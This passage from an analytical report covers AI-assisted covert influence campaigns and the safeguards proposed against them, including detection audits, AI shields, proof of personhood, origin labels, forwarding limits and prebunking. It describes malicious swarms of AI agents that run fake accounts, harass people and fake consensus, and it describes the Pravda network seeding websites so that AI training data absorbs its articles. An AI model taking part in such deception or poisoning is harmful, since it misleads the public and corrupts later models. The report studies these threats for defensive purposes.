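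Removing a campaign's accounts also tends to shift the campaign rather than end it, as Meta concedes. Doppelganger went quiet in late January 2026, returned in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary before its election, and has since split into several smaller campaigns. Meta argues that constant pressure makes these campaigns worse and more expensive to run. Its figures partly support this, since one offshoot, with 21 accounts and Pages, had about 1,300 followers.

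OpenAI bans covert influence operations, which it defines as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes while hiding the real identity or intentions of the people behind them. Banning an account does not stop an operator who can switch to a model running on their own computer.

### Fewer reports and less outside scrutiny

Meta published its threat reports quarterly until May 2025. The next report came in December 2025, and they now appear twice a year, according to Meta's list. The company still names operations and shares technical traces, but the public learns of the operations later. Its account of the Hungarian campaign appeared in August, months after the election.

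Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that X had cut its trust-and-safety engineers by 80% after Elon Musk bought the company. X also ended free data access for researchers and stopped publishing archives of the state-linked operations it removed. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to see how posts spread, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had investigated many such campaigns, lost most of its staff that year. Together with the closure of US government offices, these changes leave fewer people able to find a campaign or to check a company's claim that it found one. Silva and colleagues say that the lack of platform data now seriously holds back research on detection. A fall in reported campaigns could also now reflect fewer investigators rather than fewer campaigns.

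### Malicious AI swarms

The *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues gives the fullest proposal for dealing with malicious swarms, which are groups of AI agents that keep their identities over time, coordinate, adapt and need little supervision. The campaigns of 2026 only partly met that definition. The New York Times described agents that opened and ran their own accounts, but Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence in October that fully autonomous swarms were operating at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, 2026). They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility and models supplying volume and translation.

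According to the *Science* article, swarms may cause harm where ranking systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messages of uncertain origin. A swarm could create the appearance of agreement among groups that normally disagree, destroy the independence that makes collective judgement reliable, or give each community its own version of events. Swarms could also fill the web with text that later AI models learn from. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that software collecting training data will pick them up.

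Other harms would drive people out of public debate. Thousands of agents could harass a journalist in what looks like spontaneous anger, and she might withdraw before anyone showed that it was organised. Users who suspect everyone of being a bot may retreat into private groups, and some will falsely accuse real people. Platforms may respond by favouring famous and verified accounts, which would make ordinary users less visible. At the extreme, swarms could discourage particular groups from voting, or spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seemed acceptable.

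Apart from the Pravda network, these are mostly projections. Schroeder and colleagues list trends that could limit them, such as a return to accountable journalism. Platforms also lose money if users leave in disgust, though Schroeder and colleagues expect them to aim for a tolerable level of manipulation rather than none.

Their main proposal is for platforms to search continuously for improbable coordination, with public audits of the results. They doubt that companies will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Users could also switch on an "AI shield" that would score posts on their own device and label or hide those that probably come from a swarm. Because of the base rate, a shield would have to show a probability rather than a verdict, or it would mislabel many real people as bots.

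Outsiders cannot inspect a hostile swarm's workings, so Schroeder and colleagues would also test the detectors on simulated swarms released into artificial networks. These tests are useful, but simulated agents behave differently from people and their behaviour varies with the model, so detectors that pass may still fail on a real platform. Openly labelled defensive agents would respond to any manipulation that got through.

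The article's most forceful proposals are commercial penalties. Advertising markets or app stores could drop platforms that refuse to comply, and platforms would pay nothing for content spread by swarms, ignore synthetic engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. The article also proposes action against the sellers of fake engagement, who serve domestic politicians as well as foreign states. This seems well aimed, because such a seller ran the fake accounts that promoted Georgescu. Removing a platform from app stores is much blunter, because it also punishes every genuine user.

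Independent groups would share evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory". An earlier draft of the article called for United Nations backing and for companies to disclose within 24 hours whether an account was human or automated. The published version proposes a looser network of institutions and prompt disclosure of flagged accounts, with a way to deal with false positives. Dropping the fixed deadline is an improvement, because 24 hours would leave little time to review genuine users whom a detector had flagged.

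### Privacy, anonymity and political misuse

A system that looks for coordination has to record who shares what with whom. A government could use the same records that expose a troll farm to identify people who organise protests. Real protests also produce bursts of similar posts, and Schroeder and colleagues admit that these are hard to distinguish from a troll farm's activity. Judging behaviour instead of content spares a platform from deciding what is true, but it doesn't protect people whose ordinary political activity looks coordinated.

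Anonymity matters most where speaking is dangerous. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research on Egypt, where opponents of the regime used accounts without personal information and deleted posts calling for protest. Requiring everyone to use a real name would remove some fake accounts but expose these people. The follow-up therefore proposes that platforms verify users but let them post under pseudonyms, with strong legal protection against unmasking.

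In some countries, the government that would oversee detection is one of the main operators of covert seeding. According to the same article, Ethiopia's government has organised a "media army" of paid activists and influencers and uses the language of fact-checking in its own messages. Uganda blocked social media during its 2021 election in response to the removal of accounts linked to the government. A rule that lets a state order the removal of "coordinated" accounts would give such governments a respectable excuse to silence critics. Independent audits and a right of appeal help only where auditors and courts are free to rule against the government.

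User reports can also be abused. Meta already treats organised false reporting meant to get an opponent's account removed as a separate violation, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could send false reports to any shield that learns from its users.

### Comparing other safeguards

| Safeguard | What it would mainly stop | Cost to legitimate speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | One operator running thousands of accounts | Shuts out people without documents; may frighten dissidents |
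| Labels on account origin | Foreign operators posing as locals | Marks exiles and emigrants as outsiders |
| Limits on forwarding | Rapid spread through private chats | Slows true and urgent messages too |
| Protecting well-connected users | Campaigns that take over an existing audience | Small if the help is optional |
| Researcher access | Nothing directly; makes discovery more likely | Risk to users' private data |
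| Warnings in advance | Part of a message's effect | Can spread distrust of genuine posts |

Proof of personhood lets a site check that a real person is behind an account. World, the largest scheme, scans irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Porcelli proposes a less intrusive design based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer. A person would show an official credential once to an issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens. Her browser would use one token at each site. The site would learn that a person had vouched for the visitor, but not which person.

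If each person could have only one account per site, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people, any of whom might talk. This would make covert seeding considerably more expensive, but operators could still pay people to act as seeds, and on Idena, an earlier scheme, people rented out their verified identities. The limit also wouldn't show who wrote a post, because a verified person can publish a machine's text. Millions of people lack identification, and a state that issues the credential could refuse to give it to someone. The strictest version of Porcelli's design, with one identity per person and site, needs technology that nobody has deployed.

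In November 2025, X began to display origin labels, which show the country an account is based in. These labels can expose the false claim about location that is central to many operations, such as the Chinese accounts that posed as Americans opposed to data centres. They do not help against domestic campaigns, or against employees who really live where they say, like those of the Russian front in Latin America. They can also mislead users about emigrants, who wrote a substantial share of the posts in one study of Malian Twitter, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues. A foreign label would make these emigrants look like impostors in a debate about their own country.

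Forwarding limits have better evidence behind them, at least on reach. In April 2020, WhatsApp let users forward messages that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time, and it reported that the number of such messages fell by 70%. In the model of messages that pass from person to person, a rumour that each recipient passes to 1.5 others can reach most of a population. If a limit cuts that to 0.9, one seed reaches about ten people on average before the rumour dies out. The platform can apply the limit without reading messages or judging whether they are true or who sent them. But the limit slows a cholera warning as much as a lie, and it also affects opposition groups in Zimbabwe, which organise on WhatsApp. WhatsApp's figure also doesn't measure any effect on beliefs.

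The case for protecting well-connected users is still theoretical. Gaitonde and colleagues model a defender who can make some people harder to influence, for example by teaching them to recognise fake accounts, but has a fixed amount of protection to allocate. The adversary then chooses the best attack given that allocation. They prove that, for many versions of this problem, a computer can efficiently find the allocation that limits the worst damage. The defender shouldn't automatically start with the most popular users, since radicalising them barely changed disagreement in the models described earlier. Protecting them makes more sense against a campaign that needs their audience. Optional help, such as checking who is behind a lucrative contract, might have spared the Tenet Media commentators embarrassment without restricting anyone.

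Giving researchers access to platform data doesn't stop a campaign by itself, but it improves most of the other safeguards, because outsiders need data to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. The main risk is to users' privacy, since more people would see their posts and contacts. Vetting researchers and keeping the data on secure systems reduce that risk without limiting what anyone may say.

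Warning people in advance, or prebunking, teaches them to recognise manipulative techniques. In a 2022 field experiment on YouTube led by the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek, a short video improved viewers' recognition of such techniques by about 5% when they were tested within a day. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also cite a study in Kenya and Nigeria in which prompts to think about accuracy reduced people's intentions to share misinformation about COVID-19. Neither result shows that people resist a campaign months later. Warnings about false crowds could also lead people to dismiss real ones, and the earlier draft of the *Science* article acknowledges that propagandists could exploit this suspicion. Warnings that explain how to check an account give people an alternative to doubting everyone.
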